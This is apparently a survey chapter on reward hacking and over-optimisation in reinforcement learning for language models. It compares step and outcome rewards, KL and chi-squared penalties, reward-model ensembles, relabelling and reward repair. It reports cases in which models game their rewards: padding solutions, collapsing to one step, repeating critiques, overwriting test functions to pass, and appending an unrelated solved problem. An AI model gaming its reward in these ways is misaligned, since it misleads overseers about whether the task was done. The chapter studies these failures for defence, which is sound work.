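For language models, the dense reward often comes from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of process reward models to Lightman and colleagues, who had people label every reasoning step in the PRM800K dataset.

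Human labels for steps are expensive, so other teams estimate them from repeated completions, as two of the methods in Prakash and Buvanesh's star puzzle did. According to Yang and colleagues, labels estimated this way are often worse than human judgements. This approach also works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so when success is very rare, the step labels have to come from experts or a stronger model.

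The designers must then combine the step scores into a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives one version, in which q is the estimated probability that step z_t is correct, given the problem x and the solution so far:

$$r_t = \log q(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_{1:t})$$

The formula for combining step scores matters a great deal because the policy controls how many steps it writes. The next table compares four formulas on three invented proofs. The first proof is sound and has five steps that score 0.9 each. The second has 19 trivial steps that score 0.95 each and one false step that scores 0.1. The third puts a doubtful argument into a single step that scores 0.8.

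| Proof | Sum of scores | Average score | Sum of logarithms | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, five steps | 4.5 | 0.900 | −0.53 | 0.9 |
| Padded, with one false step | 18.2 | 0.908 | −3.28 | 0.1 |
| Everything in one step | 0.8 | 0.800 | −0.22 | 0.8 |

The sum and the average both rank the padded proof highest, and the sum of logarithms ranks the single step highest. Only ranking by the lowest step score puts the sound proof first, and it would not if the scorer had given the false step a high score.

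### How policies exploit step scores

Training runs have produced both kinds of distortion. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that the number of steps in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's solutions grew steadily along with the reward when the average step score made up 40% of the reward and the verdict on the whole solution 60%. Under another formula, with no penalty related to the number of steps, the solutions shrank to a single step.

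*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a similar collapse. Its researchers compared each answer's step scores with the average for other answers to the same problem, in a way that penalised answers with more steps. The model learned to write one enormously long step, which defeats the purpose of checking a solution step by step. In other runs, it answered mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The paper attributes the collapse to the usual practice of adding up future step scores and proposes using the lowest of them instead. Yang and colleagues say this substantially reduces the problem. The researchers also added a reward for answers that a program could verify.

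The clearest case of over-optimisation comes from a model that writes critiques of other models' answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded the model both for reaching the right verdict (the outcome reward) and for writing critiques similar to human ones (the process reward). Late in training, the model kept repeating the same critique, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the scorer to check for repetition first, which fixes this problem but may not prevent the model from exploiting the process reward in other ways.

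A single score for the whole response can also be exploited when a learned model assigns it, so these cases do not show that step scores are always worse. *ScalePRM* also tested rewards based only on such a score. The policy failed to solve the assigned problem, added a different problem with a correct solution, and received full marks.

### DeepSeek's choice of checked outcomes

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek made the best-known decision against using learned rewards for reasoning. Its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy, which a program checked by a fixed rule, for instance by running the code, and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek's researchers used neither outcome nor process reward models for these tasks because they had observed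 that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

They had also tried process reward models early in the project and given them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several research projects, lists their reasons:

- General reasoning does not divide neatly into small steps.
- Whether an intermediate step is correct is itself hard to judge.
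- A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the scorer to keep up complicates the whole system.

Only the last of these is about exploitation, and one project's experience is not enough to support the word "inevitably". DeepSeek also still used some learned rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the final stage of R1's training added learned preference scores for helpfulness and safety, which no simple rule can check. The theorem-proving task has the same difficulty, because a program cannot check a proof in ordinary prose as simply as it can compare a number with the right answer.

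### Fewer openings or less room

Yang and colleagues make a more general case for checked outcomes. They argue that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer "fewer degrees of freedom", since each component that designers add to a reward gives a policy something new to exploit. The opposite view is that dense rewards leave less room for cheating, because a policy that must get every step right cannot skip to the result. Yang and colleagues partly agree, and warn that rewarding outcomes alone can encourage answers that are right for the wrong reasons.

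Results differ on whether partial credit works better than a reward for complete success. In *ACE-SQL* (2026), one part of a system for querying databases learned to pick the relevant columns. A reward for an exact match improved that part by 2.7 points. Partial credit improved it by only 0.8 points and made the whole system 1.5 points worse than before this training, perhaps because the part learned to make plausible but incomplete selections. But in *Wan-R1* (2026), which trained video generators to solve visual puzzles, partial credit for following the correct path clearly beat a reward for complete success. This partial credit worked because a program compared each path with the correct one. A learned scorer tested in the same paper gave high scores to wrong paths if the movement looked smooth and purposeful.

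In other studies, the effect of a sparse reward depended on the model or was limited to the speed of training. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), models had to put the parts of a document back in order. Exact-match and partial-credit rewards worked about equally well on a Llama model, but the exact-match reward did much worse on a Qwen model. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. A sparse reward slowed its training, but it eventually performed as well as an agent trained with a dense reward.

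*AlphaCNOT* combines dense and sparse rewards. It used partial credit until the model could solve circuits, then switched to a reward for success alone. This worked better than partial credit on its own, which makes sense if a dense reward helps mainly by making success common enough for the sparse reward to work. The second stage requires a correct sparse reward.

Few experiments compare how much cheating the two kinds of reward cause. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) does so with a language model that writes programs and can cheat by replacing the function that tests them. In one version, the model received a reward only for passing every test, and in the other, its reward was proportional to the number of tests passed. Cheating became dominant slightly later with proportional rewards, but the difference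 was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the models cheated almost equally.

The small delay, if it is real, arose after the first cheat. The model discovered cheating no later, but its first 50 cheats received less of an advantage over other answers. Suppose one program in a group of 16 cheats and earns the full score of 1. The cheat is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average if the other 15 earn nothing, but only 2.0 if they earn partial credit spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. Training methods such as GRPO often use this standardised difference, so partial credit for honest answers weakens the reinforcement of the cheat. That would matter most when real success is rare, because under an all-or-nothing reward almost no other answer then earns anything.

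Both rewards in this experiment came from the same tests and had the same loophole. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of partial credit and gives little support to either general claim. Proportional credit added no new way to cheat, because it used no new judge, and it left the old loophole open, because the number of tests passed doesn't show how the program passed them. A process reward model does score the steps, but it adds a learned judge that a policy can exploit. Whether each reward checks something hard to fake seems to matter more than how many rewards there are.

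This experiment confirms that automatic tests are proxies too. The model learned to cheat even though the reward used no learned scorer, and requiring it to pass every test did not prevent this. Wrong programs can also pass weak tests without any deliberate tampering. It is much harder to get a wrong proof past a formal proof checker, but the checker verifies a formal translation of the theorem, and a mistake in that translation can produce a different statement that is easy to prove.

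## Limiting how far the policy is optimised

Learned scorers and automatic tests can both be wrong, so designers often accept a flawed proxy and limit how far training can exploit it. They can keep the policy close to the reference policy, stop training early, or lower the reward wherever the reward model seems unreliable. All of these defences discourage unfamiliar outputs, which is a problem when the truly successful outputs are unfamiliar too.

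### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. Both defences depend on the proxy being roughly right near the reference policy and on there being worthwhile improvements nearby.

A strong enough penalty can eliminate over-optimisation, but it can also limit how much the true reward improves. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a penalty of β = 0.2, and the final gold reward was significantly lower than with a weaker penalty and a better reward signal.

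When success is rare, the policy needs a weaker KL penalty (a smaller β) to reach a high success rate. Suppose the reward is exactly right, with 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. A policy that starts at a 30% success rate reaches 90% with β = 0.33. With the same β, a policy that starts at 0.1% reaches only 2%, and it needs β = 0.11 to reach 90%. If the reward contains errors, the weaker penalty magnifies them more. A failure that scores 0.2 too high becomes 1.8 times as likely relative to other failures at β = 0.33, and 6.2 times as likely at β = 0.11.

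Designers also have to choose how strong to make the penalty or when to stop. They can't use the proxy reward to decide, because it keeps rising after the true reward has peaked, so someone must measure the true reward from time to time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, they need to check about 40 outputs from before the fall and 40 from after it. For a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, they need about 23,500 of each.

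People checking the proofs can skip those that the scorer rejects if it hardly ever rejects a valid one. With a false positive rate of 1%, this would leave fewer than 300 proofs to read from each batch at first, but the saving shrinks as the policy learns to write proofs that the scorer accepts. Stopping when the success rate fails to improve is also risky, because even with a perfect scorer the rate stays nearly flat for the first half of the distance.

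### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

The KL penalty came into use without any guarantee about the true reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a different penalty that has such a guarantee. They count a reward function as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They then redefine reward hacking as optimising a policy for a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy earns.

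Requiring a positive correlation excludes functions such as the negative of the true reward, which nobody would choose as a proxy. The definition is far less strict than Skalse and colleagues' unhackability, which almost no imperfect proxy satisfies. It also differs from over-optimisation, because a policy's true reward can fall from its peak and still be higher than the reference policy's.

To measure how far a policy has moved, Laidlaw and colleagues use its visit counts, rescaled to add up to 1. If μ(s,a) is the rescaled count for action a in state s, the chi-squared divergence is

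$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

Let Δ be the policy's gain in average true reward over the reference policy, and Δ̃ its gain in average proxy reward. Each is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

provided that the policy never does anything that the reference policy never does.

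The proof splits the standardised proxy reward into ρ times the standardised true reward and a remainder, which has variance 1 − ρ² under the reference policy. Moving the policy away from the reference by a χ² divergence of χ² can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

The bound leads to a training objective of the average proxy reward minus a penalty, λ√χ². Here λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), so a weaker correlation ρ requires a stronger penalty.

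This penalty differs from the usual one in two ways. First, it punishes rare outputs much more heavily. An output that becomes 1,000 times as probable enters the KL average as log 1,000, or about 6.9, but the chi-squared average as 999. Second, it counts the states a policy reaches, whereas the usual penalty compares only the actions chosen in each state. For example, an insulin controller can give slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions look almost normal while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a language model that gives one answer to each prompt, counting the states reached and comparing actions are equivalent.

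### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks, and on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward. They also used a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median true reward of five runs, and higher is better.

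| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Trained on proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not run | 8.54 |

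Without a penalty, every policy scored well below the reference policy. The chi-squared penalty did better than the usual KL penalty in all five environments, most clearly in the insulin task, where the KL penalty brought no improvement. In the epidemic task, however, a KL penalty on visited states did better still, reaching −10.24. With the language model, the chi-squared penalty's main advantage was consistency. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the reference policy's 52% to 54% of the time across the five chi-squared runs. With the KL penalty, the range was 12% to 54%, because the policy hacked the reward in one run.

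However, the table shows each method at its best strength, which the researchers needed the true reward to find. In the traffic task, using a quarter of the best chi-squared strength lowered the true reward from −1.15 to −54.35 thousand. Designers who cannot measure the true reward could easily set the strength too low.

### The bound when success is rare

In the theorem-proving task, where μ is just the probability of each proof, raising the success rate from p to p′ takes a chi-squared divergence of at least

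$$\chi^2_{\min} = \frac{(p'-p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to a target of 90%. The scorer again accepts every valid proof and 1% of failures. The last column gives the success rate the bound guarantees for a policy that actually succeeds 90% of the time and has moved no further than necessary.

| Starting success rate | Correlation | Least chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed success rate |
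|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.98 | 1.7 | 79% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 7.1 | 65% |
| 1% | 0.71 | 80 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.30 | 809 | None |

The guarantee is useful when the policy starts at 30%. When it starts at 0.1%, the bound rules out only a fall of more than 196 percentage points, which is impossible anyway. In general, a policy that takes this shortest route is guaranteed to improve only if the correlation exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.71, even when its real improvement is very large.

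The bound does give a guarantee for a less heavily optimised policy, one that writes only proofs the scorer accepts, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy. Its real success rate is 9.1%, which is the scorer's precision, up from 0.1% for the reference policy. The bound guarantees 4.7%. The penalised objective selects this policy, so the penalty permits a large and safe relative improvement, but it can't make success common.

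These figures also depend on the designers knowing the correlation, which they would have to estimate from about ten valid proofs in 10,000 attempts. A low error on the reference policy's outputs is weak evidence of a high correlation, because at a success rate of 0.1% even a proxy that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of only 0.001. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the correlation is at least 1 − ε if the mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of the true reward. To guarantee a correlation of 0.9 with this bound, the error would have to be below 0.021 at a success rate of 30%, but below 0.0001 at a success rate of 0.1%.

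### Training against the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the guarantee. Their method considers every possible true reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy, finds the one under which the current policy does worst, and trains the policy to do as well as possible in that case. The worst case has an exact formula:

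$$\Delta \;\ge\; \rho\,\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde\Delta^2}$$

Because of the subtraction under the last square root, only movement that does not raise the proxy reward reduces a policy's guarantee. In the theorem-proving example, the guarantee for the policy that reaches 90% rises from 79% to 86% if it started at 30%, but there is still no guarantee if it started at 0.1%. For the policy that writes only accepted proofs, the guarantee rises from 4.7% to 9.1%, which is exactly its real success rate, and the remaining limit comes from the scorer.

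Liu and colleagues ran their method in the same five environments, with rewards rescaled so that the reference policy averages 0. In the traffic task, its worst-case true reward was −268, compared with about −19,600 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method, but its actual true reward was lower (12.7 against 16.9). The trade-off was similar for the language model, where the worst case was better (−0.10 against −1.84) and the actual reward was lower (5.4 against 8.3).

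All of these worst cases are below zero. Even with true rewards that are not sparse, neither method could guarantee that its policy was better than the reference policy, although the robust policies were better in all five environments.

Knowing more about the true reward helps. In one version, Liu and colleagues assumed it was a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. The worst case then rose above zero, to 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the epidemic task. It fell back to −0.12 and −0.17 when the true reward included features missing from the proxy. Nobody has a suitable list of features for the validity of a proof.

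The method still needs a value for ρ. Liu and colleagues point out that Laidlaw and colleagues tuned theirs using the true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues used the worst-case return instead. A poor choice of ρ can make the trained policy do worse than the reference policy. In the tomato world, the reference policy earned 5.96. Training with ρ = 0.4 raised this to 8.24, but ρ = 0.1 earned only 0.13 and ρ = 0.9 only 0.37. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value.

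Both methods also use a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues found that the original version trained this network too briefly to detect behaviour the reference policy never showed. Longer training reduced such behaviour in the traffic and tomato tasks. In the epidemic and insulin tasks the network detected none of it, possibly because it could not recognise rare events, and successes in a sparse task are rare.

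### Ensembles of reward models

Another defence is to train several reward models and compare their scores. Members of such an ensemble tend to agree on outputs like those in the training data and to differ on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement is a warning that the scores are unreliable. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{uncertainty}} = R_{\text{mean}} - c\,\mathrm{Var}_i(R_i)$$

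The uncertainty-weighted score subtracts c times the variance between members. Here are some invented scores from five members, with c = 0.5.

| Output | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer of a familiar kind | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Bad answer that one member overrates | 3.0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Bad answer that all members overrate | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
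| Excellent answer of a new kind | 2.0, 0.1, 1.5, −0.2, 1.1 | 0.90 | −0.2 | 0.55 |

The mean ranks the answer that one member overrates above the familiar good answer, while the two cautious scores rank them correctly. None of the scores reveals an error that all five members share. The cautious scores also rank the excellent new answer below the familiar one.

In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, a reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and each of the five ensemble members in the main experiments had 44 million. The members were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

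With best-of-n, the researchers went up to 12,500 draws, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Neither cautious score led to over-optimisation, but the mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large. The ensembles' benefit persisted with larger reward models and more data.

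Those results depend on the members making different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because members can share errors. Liu and colleagues later used that paper's ensemble as a comparison in their language-model test. The ensemble reached the highest proxy reward of the methods compared, but its true reward was only 16.12, compared with 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.32 for the robust method and 16.51 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

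Shared errors matter more when success is rare. Suppose each of the five members accepts 1% of failures, and all five accept the same 0.1% of failures. Requiring all five to accept gives a precision of 99.8% at a success rate of 30%, but only 50% at a success rate of 0.1%. Adding more members of the same kind would not help. Shared errors are also more likely when success is rare, because all the members learn from the same few successes. If all ten valid proofs in the training data use the same notation, every member may learn to reward the notation.

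### Discounting uncertain rewards

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trains several networks to estimate the return from each action and measures how much their estimates vary. The method also measures how much annotators' ratings of the same action vary. The more the estimates or the ratings vary, the less weight the reward gets during training.

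Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in grid worlds, and almost no safety violations with annotation noise of 10% to 30%. The annotators were simulated, so the experiments do not show whether disagreement among real annotators reliably indicates errors in the reward.

The method assumes that the average error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the two uncertainties, so large errors should come with visible disagreement. Ziegler and colleagues' summariser is a counterexample on the human side, since labellers overwhelmingly preferred summaries that mostly copied the source. For models, the clearest counterexample arises when success is rare. If several reward models have all learned to score every proof zero, they agree perfectly but are as wrong as possible about every valid proof.

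### When real success looks unfamiliar

Penalising unfamiliar outputs protects against exploits, but it also penalises any real success that the training data never contained. If the reference policy writes a certain kind of valid proof once in a million attempts, a policy that writes such proofs half the time must have a KL divergence from the reference policy of at least 6.2 nats, and a chi-squared divergence of at least about 250,000. The same minimums apply to an equally rare kind of false proof. Only the reward model's score could distinguish the two, and the designers have already decided not to trust that score on unfamiliar outputs.

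The guarantees do not help if the reference policy never produces the proof. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound cannot rise if improvement requires an action that the reference policy never takes. In Liu and colleagues' worst case, the reward for such an action can be arbitrarily bad. Ensembles may reward a new kind of proof, but only if their members happen to agree that it is good.

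How much this matters depends on the system's purpose. An insulin controller that stays close to accepted practice is working as intended, and missing an unusual improvement is a minor loss compared with harming a patient. A system for proving new theorems may have no value unless it produces something unfamiliar.

The most practical response is to raise the policy's success rate before optimising it against the scorer. If training on expert proofs raises the rate from 0.1% to 10%, the chi-squared divergence needed to reach 90% falls from 809 to 7.1, and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound then guarantees a success rate of at least 65%. This assumes that the scorer still accepts only 1% of failures. The designers would have to recheck this, because a policy that has learned from experts may write more convincing false proofs.

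Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that if the reference policy is nearly optimal, a policy with a good bound will be nearly optimal too. Their experiments started from strong policies. The traffic policy imitated a standard model of human driving, the insulin policy imitated a controller tuned by the simulator's designers, and the epidemic policy learned partly from strategies real governments had used. The tomato policy was trained on the true reward, with some random actions added afterwards. The results are therefore good evidence for careful improvement on competent behaviour, but much weaker evidence about starting from a policy that almost never succeeds.

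Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments provide more direct support, since demonstrations made reward learning work in games where comparisons alone had achieved nothing. Demonstrations can't show a kind of success that nobody has achieved, but solutions to easier or related problems may help. In Prakash and Buvanesh's star puzzle, practice on moderately easier versions was enough.

Designers who have no demonstrations can improve the policy cautiously and then stop to check its outputs. In the theorem-proving task, further optimisation against the scorer cannot raise the penalised policy's success rate above 9.1%. At that rate, an expert reading the policy's proofs would find a valid one in about every 11, compared with one in every 1,000 from the reference policy. The expert could therefore collect real successes, and convincing failures to compare them with, by reading about a ninetieth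 as many proofs.

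## Correcting the reward model and its feedback

The valid proofs and convincing but invalid ones that an expert collects are also new training data for the scorer. Unlike limiting optimisation, training the scorer on these new labels can remove some of its errors, so the policy can safely train for longer.

### Relabelling during training

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training. As a defence against over-optimisation, this online relabelling repeats five steps:

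1. The policy trains against the current reward model, and its proxy reward rises.
2. If the reward model overrates some kind of failure, the policy produces that failure more and more often.
3. The designers sample the policy's latest outputs, and people label or compare them.
4. The designers refit the reward model on the old and new labels together, which lowers the score of the overrated failure.
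5. The policy trains against the refitted model and either improves or finds another loophole.

The policy searches for the reward model's errors as it trains, so finding them takes no labels. A loophole that affects one output in a million is almost impossible to find by sampling the reference policy, but it becomes common once the policy exploits it, and new labels can then correct it. This is why Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

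Relabelling works only if the labels arrive quickly enough. Suppose people check 100 outputs per round, and a loophole initially appears in one output in a million. If training multiplies its odds by ten between rounds, people will almost certainly see it before it appears in more than 10% of outputs. If training multiplies the odds by 10,000, the loophole appears in 1% of outputs by the next check. People will miss it in that check 37% of the time, and by the following check it will appear in 99% of outputs.

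When success is rare, closing one loophole also raises precision less. In the theorem-proving task, the scorer accepts 100 valid and 999 false proofs in every 100,000 attempts. Suppose the false ones fall into 20 equally common kinds, and each round eliminates one kind. After ten rounds, precision rises only from 9.1% to 17%, and it takes 18 rounds to reach 50%. With a success rate of 30%, precision would be 97.7% before the first round. If every output in a labelled sample is a failure, the reward model learns what to avoid but not what to reward.

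Every round of relabelling takes expert time, a refit and more policy training, and a refit can make the policy worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested a version of online relabelling that collects labels for the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. In some tasks, the policy's true reward fluctuated or declined as labels accumulated, because a small change in the learned reward can completely change which policy is best. Designers who cannot measure the true reward would not know which round to keep.

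### A reward model that follows the policy

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, call retraining the whole reward model in every round "computationally prohibitive". Their method needs less computation and uses the policy's hidden states, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a text. These numbers change during training, so they carry information about how the policy has changed.

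An ordinary reward model turns an answer into a summary vector and the vector into a score. Huang and colleagues add a small module that extracts relevant information from the policy's hidden states and mixes it into the summary, with a weight that grows during training. After each policy update, they pair the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and treat the higher-scoring one as preferred. They train only the small module and the final scoring layer on these pairs, with an extra term that widens the gaps between scores.

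They tested the method with two chat models and a summarising model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and on summaries of Reddit posts. All the results use the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Reward model | Llama 3 8B, chat | Qwen2.5 3B, chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 30.2% | 26.0% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.8% | 27.0% | 66.9% |
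| Hidden states added, no updates | 27.4% | 20.5% | 50.6% |
| Hidden states added and updated | 38.2% | 31.2% | 81.6% |

The chat models' answers also became shorter, so length does not explain the gain. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with Qwen and to 78.6% with Llama.

The method uses no new human labels, which is a serious weakness when success is rare. In more than 99% of groups of eight attempts at the theorem, no proof is valid, so the software would label one failure as better than another. If the scorer accepts a false proof, that proof becomes the preferred example and the update reinforces the error. This is less of a problem in chat and summarisation, where the highest-scoring answer in a group usually is better than the lowest.

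### Repairing a written reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a reward that a person has written and use comparisons to learn only a correction. The repaired reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′ is

$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s')$$

Here g_t is a neural network, refitted in each round t on all the comparisons so far. Any possible true reward equals the written reward plus some correction, so this form can represent all of them. The hope is that the written reward is wrong about only a few moves, which would make the correction easier to learn than a whole reward.

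In the traffic task, the written reward is average speed, and the policy learns to block the on-ramp. Suppose a run with a blocked ramp scores 10 and an ordinary run scores 7, but the judge prefers the ordinary run. For the reward model to predict that choice with 95% confidence, the ordinary run has to end up 3 points ahead. The correction could raise the ordinary run to 13 or lower the blocked one to 4, and a standard preference loss has no reason to favour either. The researchers therefore add two terms:

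$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second covers pairs that the written reward already ranks as the judge does, and keeps the correction for both runs near zero. The third covers pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, and keeps the correction for the preferred run near zero, so the model mostly lowers the score of the other run. This suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, which the researchers consider the usual cause of reward hacking. The weights on the second and third terms shrink over the rounds, so the data can eventually override this assumption.

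### Choosing which runs to compare

In each round, the judge compares runs of the policy trained on the current repaired reward with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The first policy exploits the latest loophole in that reward, and the reference runs give the judge a contrast.

The full version of the method first checks whether this standard pair of policies is informative enough. It keeps a set of policies that could still be the best, given the comparisons so far, and measures how much any two of them differ in features that past comparisons have covered poorly. The method uses the standard pair if both policies are in the set and their difference is more than 1/C₁ of the largest difference between any two policies in the set. Otherwise, it compares the two policies in the set that differ most. Setting C₁ to zero skips the check.

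With the check, the researchers prove a bound on cumulative regret, which is the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds:

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \tilde{O}\Big(C_1\big(\kappa\sqrt{\lambda}\,W + \kappa\sqrt{d} + BW\sqrt{d}\big)\sqrt{Td}\Big)$$

In this bound, d is the number of features, B and W limit the size of the features and their weights, λ is a regularisation constant, and κ is large when some choices are almost certain. Since the bound grows with √T, running 100 times as many rounds raises the bound on total regret only about tenfold, so the bound on the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth. An earlier method that learns the reward from scratch has the same bound up to constants, so the theory does not show that a written reward saves comparisons.

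The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features, that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that B and W are known, and that the designers know how the environment responds to each action. A second theorem drops the last assumption for environments with finitely many states and actions, and its bound also grows with √T. In the theorem-proving task, the first assumption would require known features whose weighted sum equals validity.

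A separate result covers the simpler version with C₁ = 0. If the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the judge never errs and compares runs by regret, that the repaired reward fits every comparison, and that the data include every run either policy can produce. The result does not guarantee that the policy will stop changing. If the reference policy proves the theorem once in 1,000 attempts, the result guarantees only that an unchanging trained policy has a success rate of at least 0.1%.

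### Results in four environments

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the simpler version, which the regret bounds do not cover, in the traffic, epidemic, insulin and tomato environments. The written rewards had serious flaws. For example, the epidemic reward left out the political damage from lockdowns, and the insulin reward gave more weight to the cost of treatment than to the patient's health. A program compared whole runs using the true reward, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry formula.

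After two corrections, the method achieved much higher true reward than every alternative in three environments and matched online relabelling in traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four environments and always outperformed the reference policy. It also beat the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, which need a better reference policy than these tests supplied. With only three runs per method, the advantage was statistically significant at some stage in every environment except traffic.

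Both parts of the method mattered. With the standard loss, performance was lower and much less stable, because the repaired reward overvalued the reference policy's mistakes. An alternative that also corrected the written reward, but chose pairs by disagreement between models, could not learn an adequate correction even from many comparisons. The full method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random, and when the written reward was not too generous.

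A frozen copy of the repaired reward reliably trained new policies, unlike the frozen reward models of Ibarz and colleagues in their three hardest games. Longer training on the frozen copy maintained or improved the true reward in the traffic and epidemic tasks, but eventually lowered it in the insulin task, where the repair had delayed over-optimisation without eliminating it.

### Written rewards for sparse tasks

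A hand-written reward can help most where learning a reward from scratch fails. If a rough reward for approaching the key in *Montezuma's Revenge* raised the share of clips containing a success from 0.1% to 10%, the share of informative pairs, in which only one clip contains a success, would rise from 0.2% to 18%. Comparisons could then correct the rough reward, for instance if the agent learned to hover near the key without taking it.

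Comparing runs with those of a reference policy does not always help. If one policy succeeds with probability a and the other with probability b, the chance that exactly one run succeeds is

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

A policy that exploits a loophole may never succeed. Pairing its runs with the reference policy's is then informative only when the reference run succeeds. If that happens once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.1% of the pairs are informative, half the share in random pairs from the reference policy alone. Replacing the reference policy with an expert who succeeds half the time raises the share to 50%. The good results with a random reference policy are consistent with this, because the true rewards in those four environments are graded, so one poor run can still be clearly better than another.

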